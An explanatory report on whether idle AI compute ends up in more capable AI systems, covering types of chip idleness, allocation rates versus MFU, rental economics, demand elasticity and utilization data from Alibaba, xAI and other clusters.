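# Does idle compute reliably get absorbed into more capable AI systems?

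## What idle compute is and what it would mean for AI to absorb it

Artificial intelligence runs on computing power, or compute. The word covers both the stock of chips and the number of calculations they perform. Idle compute is the part of the stock that does no useful work. Much writing about AI assumes that little of it can stay idle for long. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), for example, attributes the rising rental prices of four-year-old chips that year to "enough demand to saturate all available chips".

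That claim is about whether spare compute gets used. Many arguments depend on the larger claim that developers will use it to create AI systems that can do more than today's. Getting from the first claim to the second takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

### Chips, FLOP and what developers do with them

AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. Most are GPUs, a type of chip first developed for video game graphics and now sold mainly by Nvidia. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium.

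Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, though the legal definition in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* also covers assigning a value to such a number. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989.4 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, according to the code in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). At that rate, one H100 would perform about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, according to an estimate reported by the publication Transformer.

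Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and actual performance can differ. The database also counts chips on delivery, which may be well before anyone switches them on.

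Developers use compute for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model does well on a body of data or tasks. Inference runs a trained model, for customers or inside the company. Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the world's most capable models, do both all the time. The final training run is the one that produces a released model. Before it, the company does trial runs, trains models it never releases, and uses models to generate text for training other models. Research compute is the compute used for this earlier work and the final run.

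Research compute includes some inference as well as training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training then favors the attempts that succeeded. The chip runs inference to produce those attempts, but this work counts as research compute because its purpose is to produce a better model.

### Four ways for a chip to be idle

Some chips sit idle because they lack electricity or a building to go in, and no amount of customer demand can put them to use until they have both. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips but not enough "warm shells", finished buildings with electricity, to put them in (reported in TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million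 H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Nobody counted the uninstalled chips, so the range comes entirely from the assumed delay. The uninstalled share would be large under either assumption because the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, which means the last few months' deliveries make up much of it.

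Other chips are switched on and available to rent, but nobody rents them. A cloud company loses every chip-hour it fails to sell because, as *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) points out, it cannot store the hour and sell it later. Direct counts of unrented chips are hard to find, so the nearest evidence is price. Epoch AI reports that hourly rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which does not suggest that many chips were unrented at that time.

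Chips with paying customers can also sit idle. Companies that serve models to the public keep enough chips for the busiest hour, because loading a model onto extra chips takes too long to meet a sudden rush. Zhu notes that much of such a fleet therefore sits idle for a good part of the day. Some providers sell this spare capacity at half price to customers who can wait up to a day for an answer.

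An extreme case comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,000 of its rarely used model services, which together held about 4,000 chips. About 3,000 of those chips received only automatic health checks, and no genuine requests, in either of the two weeks studied. Ant kept the services running in case engineers needed to return to an older version or run a test. The team chose services with low traffic, so the results are weak evidence about Ant's fleet as a whole. For the 1,100 chips that did have traffic in an ordinary week, the paper calculates that other work, including reinforcement learning, could use at most 38% of chip time if the owner could get a chip back within seconds. If restarting took four minutes, that share fell to less than 8%. The amount of reserved chip time that other work can use therefore depends partly on how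 quickly the chips can be returned.

Reserved chips can also sit idle because a job never starts computing. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) used 40 million execution records from Alibaba's published cluster logs and found that 52.7% belonged to jobs that had a place on a machine with enough chips but never became ready to compute. The share of chip-hours could be quite different.

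The fourth kind of idleness occurs within jobs that are running normally. A chip can often calculate faster than memory and the network can deliver data, so it spends part of its time waiting. Other users mostly cannot use this time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster with 319 GPUs, explains that in many clusters a job holds whole chips for its entire reservation, even if it needs only a fraction of their power. Better software can recover some of the lost time but not all of it, because a chip's peak speed is a theoretical figure that real training runs rarely approach.

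### How a cluster can be 95% full and run at 30%

The allocation rate is the share of chips assigned to some customer or job, whether or not they are calculating. It catches the unrented chips and misses the waiting ones. For those there is model FLOP utilization, or MFU: the useful calculations a job performs, divided by what its chips could perform at peak speed. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, write it as

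MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP needed per token) / peak FLOP per second

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 420 billion FLOP per token. If a cluster trains it at 707 tokens per second per H100, each chip does 297 trillion useful FLOP per second out of a possible 989 trillion, and the MFU is 30%.

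Suppose the scheduler for a cluster of 1,000 H100s assigns 950 of them to such jobs. The allocation rate is 95%, so the operator can truthfully call the cluster almost full. The jobs make progress 80% of the time and lose the rest to start-up, crashes and reloading. While making progress, they reach 37.5% of peak speed, so their MFU over the whole period is 0.80 × 0.375 = 30%. Counting the 50 unassigned chips, the cluster does 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of the arithmetic it could theoretically do.

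The split into three factors follows *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), which measures Google's in-house TPU fleet this way. Its first factor is stricter than an allocation rate because it counts only the time when a job has all the chips it needs at once, yet it was above 95% for jobs of every size. The 80% and 37.5% in the example are invented, but a result of 30% is not unusually low. The pretraining run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) held a steady MFU of 21%, or 18% including the warm-up after restarts.

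Monitoring tools report a third figure, labeled "GPU utilization", which is the share of time the chip was executing anything at all. In almost 3,000 small training runs on single chips, Enskat and Wiesner measured it at 40 to 55% on Nvidia hardware when MFU was around 1%, and near 90% when MFU was 28 to 44%. A headline about "utilization" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

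### From a spare chip to a more capable system

For spare compute to end in better AI, five things have to happen in a row:

1. Somebody puts the spare chips to use.
2. The use is AI, and not, say, a scientific simulation.
3. The user is a frontier developer.
4. The developer spends the chips on research compute instead of serving customers.
5. The research leads to a system that can do more than before.

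If the first link holds, the chips are absorbed into use, meaning any paid or useful work. They are absorbed into capability only if that work makes AI systems able to do more than before. News about surplus chips usually concerns the early links. In 2026, for example, Elon Musk's company xAI could not make use of its Colossus 1 data center, according to Second Thoughts, and rented the whole site, about 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic. The rental settles the first three links but doesn't show how much of the site went to research and how much to answering Anthropic's customers.

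The third and fourth links are not automatic. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's running total at the end of 2025, with the rest going to smaller developers, freely available models, and uses such as social media recommendation systems. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company can also move chips between these uses from one hour to the next. The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran its public service on all its machines by day and gave some of them to research and training at night, according to its own account, reprinted in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

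An example shows how quickly the links thin out a surplus. The shares in it are illustrative, not measured. Start with 100 idle chip-hours. Cloud companies manage to sell 80. Frontier developers buy half of those, which makes 40, and spend 60% of what they bought on research compute, which makes 24. Of that, 10% goes into final training runs:

100 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 2.4 chip-hours

AI has absorbed most of the surplus if we count sales, but almost none if we count only the final training runs of released models. The 24 matters most for capability, because experiments improve models too. Developers use trial runs to find out which designs, data and training methods work, and a method that halves the compute needed for a given result improves the next model about as much as doubling the compute in its final run. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute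 in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs, and that other developers show the same pattern.

The 24 hours are only a loose estimate of the compute that improves capability. Many experiments fail or teach little, which lowers the true number, but the 40 hours that went to other buyers may include research at smaller companies and universities, which would raise it. When a frontier developer rents spare chips to serve its customers, it may also free some of its better chips for research, in which case an hour recorded as inference has in effect added to research compute. A developer's average split between research and serving may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the next spare hour.

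### Thresholds and pauses

Two debates about AI policy depend on how far along this chain spare compute gets. One concerns training compute thresholds, the amounts of FLOP above which a law places duties on a model's developer. European Union law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51* text, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s at 30% MFU would perform in about 39 days. Such a rule counts the calculations that go into training a model, so if spare chips go mainly to serving customers, or to experiments that fall outside the count, a company's compute can grow a great deal while the counted total hardly changes. The other debate is about pausing AI development. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum post that concludes there are none, describes the worry that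 chips will keep improving during a ban and developers will suddenly be able to train with much more compute when it ends. This gap is called a compute overhang. How fast developers could close it depends on what the chips were doing during the ban, since a chip in a warehouse still needs a building and power, while a chip that serves customers earns money that its owner would have to give up.

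## Economic reasons for spare compute to be used, and for it to stay unused

A company that owns an AI chip has already paid for it, and nothing it decides today will recover that money. Economists call such a cost sunk. Each hour the company can run the chip or switch it off, and running it pays if

rental price > (power draw × electricity price) + upkeep

where upkeep covers only the costs that would stop if the chip stopped, such as some repairs. The purchase price does not appear, so even a company that regrets buying a chip gains by renting it out.

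An H100 rents for far more than its electricity costs. Nvidia lists an eight-chip H100 server at 10,200 watts, or about 1.3 kW per chip, according to Mytton's *How useful is GPU manufacturer TDP for estimating AI workload energy?* Cooling and other building loads add about 14% at a specialized AI data center, based on the 2023 average in Epoch AI's power estimates, bringing the total to 1.45 kW. US industrial customers paid 8.58 cents per kilowatt-hour in March 2026, according to Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price*, so an hour of electricity for one H100 costs about 12 cents. An index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes's *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rent could fall by 95% and still cover the electricity.

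A more cautious calculation gives much the same answer. At 14.36 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US average across all kinds of customer in February (Facilities Dive, 2026), the electricity costs 21 cents an hour. If upkeep adds another 20 cents, an illustrative figure, the break-even rent is 41 cents, 85% below the October price. Even at their low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, one-year H100 contracts rented for about four times that break-even, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute.

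Developers have usually also paid for the model already. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of AI prices, puts the cost of training a commercial model at $1 million to $400 million. After that, serving another request uses only chip time, memory bandwidth and energy. A developer with a finished model and idle chips can therefore gain by selling at prices too low to have justified training the model or buying the chips.

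However, an owner may have to cut prices to rent out idle chips, so an idle hour isn't always a missed sale at the going price. For example, a hypothetical cloud company might rent out 800 of its 1,000 H100s at $3 an hour and be able to fill the other 200 only by charging everyone $2. Filling them would reduce its revenue from $2,400 an hour to $2,000, so it does better to leave them idle, even though each could earn many times the cost of its electricity. Competition weakens this motive, and so do separate discounts for customers who accept that they may lose the chip at short notice. But prices move slowly in part of the market. SemiAnalysis reports that cloud companies set a fixed price for chips that customers can rent without a contract, and rarely change it. If demand drops, some of these chips will sit idle before the companies cut the price.

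### Take-or-pay contracts and rivalry

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a developer has agreed to rent 10,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour each. If it leaves half of them idle for a day, it still owes about $329,000 for that half. Where the rent includes electricity, the only added cost of using those chips is the engineers' time. An experiment the developer values at $1,000 is then worth running, even if it would cost $50,000 at market rents.

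These contracts matter for capability because they determine who holds the surplus, which sunk-cost reasoning alone does not. According to SemiAnalysis, frontier developers dominate the market for four- and five-year rentals, often taking 50 megawatts or more at a time, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. They frequently have to commit before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, as Axios reported in *AI's compute wars*. If demand falls short, the companies best placed to do frontier research with the spare chips will already have them.

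The extra hours are free only if the developer cannot resell them. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters who sublet their clusters in parts. A developer that could get $2 an hour from a subtenant gives up $2 for each hour it keeps, which makes the $1,000 experiment much less attractive.

Competition gives developers another reason to keep their chips busy. Trask argues in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that a developer may rationally spend $100 million to train a model in three months when $10 million would do it in eight. Researchers, investors and customers all favor the company with the best model, so a five-month lead can be worth more than the extra $90 million. The sums are illustrative, but the argument is stronger for chips that a developer has already paid for. Developers also compete for customers, which makes compute more valuable for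 serving users as well as for research. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped usage at busy hours, OpenAI said it would double its limits.

### What happens when compute gets cheaper

The rebound effect is the rise in use when something becomes cheaper or more efficient. In the extreme case, called the Jevons paradox, people use so much more that total consumption of the resource goes up. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε, use is proportional to price^(−ε), so halving the price multiplies use by 2^ε.

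| Elasticity | Use after price halves | Spending after price halves | Price fall needed to fill twice as many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | down 29% | 75% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | up 41% | 37% |

When software improves, demand for chips rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1, which is the Jevons condition. If a better program halves the chip time per token, and the price halves with it, the number of chips needed changes by the same percentage as spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers use 41% more tokens, but 29% of the chips sit idle. Trask warns that this could happen suddenly, because a company can install new software the day after someone invents it. The essay's estimate that today's models waste compute by a factor of about a million rests on loose analogies with libraries, but much smaller efficiency gains could also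 leave chips idle.

A surplus of chips is easier to absorb than a jump in efficiency. If the price can fall far enough, demand will absorb the surplus at any elasticity above zero. The last column of the table shows how far the price must fall when the stock of chips doubles and nothing else changes.

Estimates of the elasticity vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used daily data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models, and where several companies often sell the same open-source model at different prices. Across 32,539 observations of such models, comparing everything on sale on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55. That figure mixes the effects of price and quality, since better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Holding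 the model fixed raised the estimate to 1.08. The preferred version, which also allows for lasting differences between sellers and for each model's day-to-day changes, gave 1.11.

The elasticity of 1.11 measures demand for one seller's copy of a model. It would just satisfy the Jevons condition if it applied to the whole market, but it also reflects customers switching to cheaper sellers without buying more tokens. OpenRouter's software does some of this switching, because it chooses a seller, partly by price, for customers who don't choose one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller and that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run. They allow that one could occur over longer periods, since firms take time to work out what to use AI for.

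At the low end, *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, found that a 10% lower price was associated with 0.5 to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. Unlike Demirer and colleagues, it compares different models without removing the effect of differences in quality, so the true response to price is probably larger.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examines a narrower question, whether customers use more tokens per request when tokens are cheaper. Two versions of the estimate gave small elasticities of 0.12 and 0.11, and another had the opposite sign, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Tokens per request from coding agents rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, as quality-adjusted prices fell. But customers also bring longer tasks to more capable models, so it is hard to say how much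 of the rise came from price.

The market's totals have the same weakness. From October to November 2026, paid token use rose 79% while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The ratio of those changes, measured in logarithms, gives an elasticity of about 1.2. That figure is weak evidence of how buyers respond to price, because the average falls whenever buyers move to cheap models, even if no seller changes a price. Cheap models such as those from Tencent and DeepSeek gained users that month. Tokens from a small model also take less chip time. H100 rental prices rose 6.7% in the same month, so the lower average token price did not come from cheaper chips.

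Token counts can also miss part of the rebound. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat in 2025, even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell steeply. Customers spent much of the saving on better models, which often need more compute per token.

A short-run elasticity somewhat below 1 seems the safest assumption for the market as a whole. If the elasticity is 0.5 and token prices move in step with rents, existing demand could fill a stock of chips about 2.6 times as large before rents fell from $2.74 to the cautious break-even of 41 cents, below which owners would gain by switching off. With an elasticity of 0.06, existing demand could fill a stock only 12% larger. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025 alone, so price cuts could not have kept chips busy at that pace without new demand.

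The market had new demand in early 2026. The one-year H100 contract price rose from $1.70 to $2.35 between October 2025 and March 2026, while chips for immediate rental sold out. SemiAnalysis calls this demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" and argues that users who get back five to ten times what they spend on AI tools will keep buying as rents rise. The same insensitivity would hurt owners in a glut, since customers who barely react to price increases may barely react to cuts. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that demand will become even less sensitive to price as AI spreads into business software and industrial machines, whose owners respond less to price than hobbyists do. The paper groups customers by judgment and does not measure their elasticities.

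### Which use the spare hours go to

All of this implies that somebody will use a spare chip, but not what they will use it for. A developer gains most by giving each extra chip-hour to whatever is worth most to it at that moment, whether that is answering customers, running experiments, training a model or subletting. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend crucially on whether growing inference compute is used to serve users or to help train models inside the company.

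Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* presents a theory of how a developer should divide its compute. The theory starts from the fact that a developer can often get the same quality of answer in two ways. The developer can train more and use less compute on each answer, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Or it can train less and let the model reason for longer, or generate several answers and keep the best. As a rule of thumb, a developer that uses ten times as much of one kind of compute can cut the other by 90%.

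Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. It could raise training to 10 and cut inference to 10 without customers noticing any change in quality. The total falls from 101 units to 20. Such savings run out when the two amounts are equal. More generally, if β factors of ten in training can replace α factors of ten in inference, the cheapest mix satisfies

training share = α / (α + β)  inference share = β / (α + β)

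With α = 2 and β = 1, two-thirds of the compute goes to training. Epoch AI expects the amount for training and the remainder to be roughly equal, because they would differ by a factor of ten only if the exchange rate differed from one-to-one by a factor of ten.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. This fits the prediction, but that may be partly luck. In the theory, the half not used for inference trains the model that customers use. At OpenAI, most of that half went to experiments, which the theory leaves out. Epoch AI also assumes that developers know future demand and that the trade-offs have not run out.

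The assumption about demand is the one that matters for a surplus. Let a developer have 100 units of compute, with 50 going to training and 50 to inference, and let the number of customer requests suddenly halve. With a one-to-one exchange rate, quality depends on training compute multiplied by compute per request. The equations then give different answers depending on what the developer is trying to do:

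| Developer's situation | Training | Inference | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can hand chips back and keeps quality the same | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Must pay for all its chips and maximizes quality | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Must pay for all its chips, and more compute per request no longer helps | 75 | 25 | 0 |

In the top row, training compute falls by 29%. With fewer requests to answer, the developer needs less total compute if it trains less and uses 41% more on each request. In the middle row, every chip stays busy because the developer doubles the compute used for each answer. The remaining customers get better answers, but training does not grow. The surplus goes to training only in the bottom row, where training compute rises by half.

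So the same fall in demand can lower training compute, leave it unchanged or raise it. For short dips, developers seem to behave as in the bottom row. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around its busy hours, and DeepSeek has moved machines from serving customers to research at night. A lasting fall is harder to predict because revenue falls too. In the demand model of *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), customers pay more per token for a better model. A developer that expects to sell half as many tokens would therefore earn less from any improvement and have less reason to pay for one. On the other hand, a better model may be its best hope of winning customers back, and it has more reason to train one if its chips are already paid for.

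### Why some chips stay idle

Companies that serve the public keep chips in reserve for busy hours, and cheaper compute gives them a reason to keep more. A company gains by adding a chip as long as

share of hours the chip is needed × earnings per busy hour > cost per hour

If a chip costs $2.74 an hour to rent and earns $13.70 an hour when busy (an invented figure), it is worth renting even if customers need it only 20% of the time. If the rent halves, 10% is enough. A lower price therefore reduces this kind of idleness only indirectly, by attracting customers who will use the chip at a discount during quiet hours and give it back quickly when demand rises.

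Companies hoard chips as insurance against a shortage. A company that gives up a chip may be unable to get another when it needs one, so it keeps the chip even when it has little use for it. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 customers with chips on flexible terms would not give them up despite higher prices, and that frontier developers renewed their rentals of older H100 clusters. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of cloud companies, reports that supply had "gone to zero" by September (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). Neither report measures how many of the held chips were idle, and many were surely busy. A lower price makes it cheaper to keep spare chips. Companies would stop hoarding if they were confident that chips would be available next month, and a falling price helps only so far as it signals that.

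Chips without electricity stay unused however cheap they are, and lower chip prices would only lengthen the queue for power. Epoch AI estimates that powering every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. The cloud company Spheron says new data centers in the busiest regions wait 24 to 36 months for approval of their power supply, though its marketing blog is a weak source for the exact figure.

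A shortage of power can also idle a working chip that easily covers its own electricity bill. An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and draws 1.45 kW earns about $1.89 per kilowatt-hour. A GB300 needs roughly 2.1 kW, going by SemiAnalysis's figures for large sites, so it earns more from the same electricity if it rents for more than about $3.90 an hour. An owner with power for only one of them would then make more by unplugging the H100. The sunk-cost rule still holds, but the cost of power is whatever the newer chip would have earned with it.

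Some chips are in the wrong place or of the wrong kind. China's rental market suffers from inconsistent hardware and scattered transactions, according to an analyst in Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026). A large training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast links between them, so many small clusters can't replace one large one, however low their price. A lower price can still attract work that fits on a single server, such as running a small model, so scattered chips are easier to use for that work than for frontier training.

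Security concerns rule out other chips for frontier developers, who have reason to keep their most valuable models off machines they do not trust. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the result of the whole training effort. *ClusterMAX 3.0* quotes a warning from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that smaller cloud companies "have limited cybersecurity". Saving a dollar an hour on rent would do little to offset that risk. Buyers who run models that anyone can download have less to lose, so a discount may well attract them.

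Finally, a company may have the chips but lack the people or data to use them. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* says that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation. If it costs a firm $500,000 to redesign a process around AI and $20,000 a year to run the model, halving the price of compute saves $10,000 a year and would probably not change the firm's decision. The products that would spare firms this effort are mostly still "in their infancy", according to a 2026 version of the study by Demirer and colleagues that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*. A frontier developer also needs people to think of experiments worth running, and economists disagree about how far more chips can make up for fewer researchers. Cheap compute eases a shortage of data where models can generate their own practice material and a program can check the answers. Otherwise, a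 lower price increases the use of compute slowly, by making it worthwhile to hire people, collect data and build products, and chips may sit unused in the meantime.

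## How busy AI chips are: utilization measurements and rental prices

In April 2026, Cast AI (2026) reported that companies' cloud GPUs had an average utilization of 5%. According to Epoch AI, rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Chips can be scarce despite such low utilization because the two figures describe different chips. Almost every study that reports utilization also defines it differently.

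### Company clusters in the cloud

Cast AI, which sells software that reduces cloud bills, measured about 23,000 clusters on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as Knowles reported in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters* (2026). The clusters run Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines. Average GPU use, measured from January 2025 to April 2026, was about equally low on all three clouds. Use varied widely within each day and between weekdays and weekends, which suggests that companies had bought enough chips for their busiest hours.

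For example, one of Cast AI's customers, the online-learning company ALLEN Digital, kept GPUs running around the clock for seven models that responded to students' questions, though the questions came only in bursts. The company eventually cut its bill by more than 70% by putting several models on each GPU and moving to smaller machines. Cast AI found almost no GPU sharing of this kind elsewhere in its sample.

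The 5% figure is probably too low for companies in general, because a company with little waste has little reason to seek out a firm like Cast AI. Cast AI did take its measurements before the companies switched on its automation, so the measurements reflect those companies' ordinary practice. But the firm also benefits when people believe that waste is common.

Large clusters could be much busier than the average. Suppose 99 clusters have 4 GPUs each and run at 4.5% utilization, while one cluster has 10,000 GPUs and runs at 50%. Average utilization is then 5% if every cluster counts equally, but 48% if every GPU does. The best cluster Cast AI describes had 136 H200s, a successor to the H100, and sustained 49%. The survey is a poor guide to utilization at frontier developers, who rent chips by the tens of thousands.

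At 5% utilization, an H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour costs about $55 per hour of actual use. Laurent Gil, Cast AI's president, blames the low utilization on hoarding, which makes chips scarcer and raises their price.

### The leaked 11% at xAI

In 2026, The Information reported that xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that, according to a leaked internal memo, their recent model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was around 11%. This is the best-known utilization figure for a frontier developer. A researcher at a rival company called it appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43% for Meta, 46% for Google and a usual range of 35 to 45%.

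MFU compares a chip's useful arithmetic with its theoretical peak, so a chip can be busy all day and still score low. The headline of the Wccftech article makes it sound as if 89% of xAI's chips were switched off. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports an MFU of 38.3% for training a standard benchmark model with 175 billion parameters on 256 H100s. In a profile of one of those chips, it spent 81.7% of each training step calculating and 16.4% exchanging data with other chips. It was idle for only 1.9%, which left almost no time for another job. Most of the gap between the 38.3% MFU and the theoretical peak came from calculating below peak speed.

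Very different situations could produce an MFU of 11%. At one extreme, every chip runs all the time on badly tuned jobs that reach 11% of peak. At the other, the jobs run at 40% of peak, like those of xAI's rivals, but only for 27.5% of the time:

0.275 × 0.40 = 0.11

In that case, another user could take over 72.5% of the chip time, but in the first case none would be free until xAI improved its software.

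The Information explains that training comes in bursts, which leaves whole chips free while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. Wccftech blames xAI's immature software and network, which keep chips waiting in the middle of a job. Both causes probably contribute, but neither article gives the proportions.

The comparison with rivals is also inexact. An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit numbers, so a job's MFU depends on which peak is used. Konishi and colleagues' benchmark did 757 trillion useful FLOP per second on each chip, which is 38% of the 8-bit peak and 77% of the 16-bit peak. If the xAI memo used the 8-bit peak for jobs that ran on 16-bit numbers, its 11% would be 22% by the usual method. The figures for Meta and Google might also describe well-tuned training runs, while the memo seems to cover all of xAI's chips. Correcting for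 these differences would still leave a gap, but perhaps one smaller than fourfold.

If better software raised xAI's utilization to 40%, its 500,000 GPUs would do 3.6 times as much useful work, equivalent to adding 1.3 million GPUs at the old utilization. Wccftech reports that xAI's target is 50% but gives no date. Outsiders could have used this wasted capacity only by taking over whole machines and running them more efficiently, as Anthropic had the chance to do when it leased xAI's Colossus 1 site. Renting a few hours at a time would not have given them access to it.

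### Alibaba's shared clusters

More detailed evidence comes from records that Alibaba has published. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 155,410 GPUs over six months of 2025. Alibaba's 81 departments shared them for uses including product recommendations and language models. High-priority jobs, which other jobs cannot interrupt, held 68% of the chips. Alibaba offered the spare chips at a discount for low-priority jobs, but could take them back at any time. With those jobs included, the allocation rate was 93%.

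Most of the low-priority work was offline inference, in which a company runs a model in bulk with no customer waiting. Almost all of it used generative models, for tasks such as evaluating models and generating data. Those tasks can help to build better models, so Alibaba's records are some direct evidence that spare chips can end up being used for research once a company has a system for lending them out. The records don't show how much of the work went into new models.

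The allocation rate was high, but many allocated chips did little calculation. Li and colleagues measured activity in the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units inside a GPU that do the arithmetic. For online inference, which made up 55% of the workload, the median job used only 6% of the available SM time. Jobs that ran Alibaba's Qwen language models had a median of 26%. A second job on the same chip could use the idle SM time, but large language models often fill the chip's memory, leaving no room for the second job's data. Two jobs on one chip can also slow each other down, which matters when customers are waiting.

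Pooling can recover some of this waste. Tom's Hardware describes an Alibaba system that switches each GPU rapidly between several models. In several months of production use, it cut the number of GPUs serving dozens of language models by 82%, from 1,192 to 213. The reduction applies to models with unpredictable demand, and a model that keeps its chips busy all day would gain much less.

Unclaimed GPUs were often hard to assign. A job that needed eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores on one machine could not use 28% of the unclaimed GPUs, mostly because other jobs on the same machines had taken the CPU cores. The share was only 5% for a job that needed one GPU and eight cores.

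Large jobs also benefit from chips that are close together. Keeping jobs under a single network switch raised the bandwidth for combining results across chips by 27%. The cluster had room for 15 jobs of 256 H20s each (a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market) if a job could spread across the whole network, but only four if each job had to fit under one switch. For the older A100, the number fell from three to zero.

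Waiting times at Alibaba are a misleading measure of demand because each department had a quota and could not request chips beyond it. Work that would have exceeded a quota never joined the queue, so the median wait of one second does not show that chips were plentiful.

In the same records, 52.7% of jobs never became ready to compute. Zhang and Liao show that this was mainly a problem with offline inference, where only 42% of records became ready, compared with 92% for training. They also report that such jobs held 44% of GPUs before an improvement to the scheduler, but that figure comes from replaying the records in a simulation, so it does not measure the share of Alibaba's chips that were idle.

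The records do not cover the work closest to the frontier, because Alibaba pretrains its largest models on separate clusters with its newest hardware.

### Clusters used to develop models

Konishi and colleagues report rare data on a cluster used only to develop language models. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a Japanese project used 800 H100s to further train two existing models, each with about 70 billion parameters, for medical work. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers (136 to 256 chips) had a median GPU utilization of 98.4%. Jobs on one or two servers spent around 70 to 75% of their time below 20% utilization, because they were for tasks like preparing data and evaluating models.

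Most jobs on this cluster were therefore inefficient, but most of its occupied chip time was well used. Single-server jobs made up 77% of all jobs and took 1.8% of the chip time. Jobs on at least 17 servers made up 3% of all jobs and took 73% of the chip time. A study that averages utilization over jobs, as many do, would make this cluster look mostly idle.

About 17% of jobs failed, but they used just 0.3% of the occupied chip time because most of them crashed early. Jobs that people canceled used 73.5%. That time wasn't necessarily wasted, since researchers often set a training run to go on longer than they expect to need, watch its progress, and stop it once it no longer improves.

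The 98.4% is the share of time the chips were executing anything at all, and benchmark runs on the same machines had MFUs of 36 to 41%. It also excludes hours when no job was assigned to the chips. It is at best suggestive of how busy a frontier developer's chips are, because a team of researchers who invent new methods will run more small experiments than a team that adapts two finished models.

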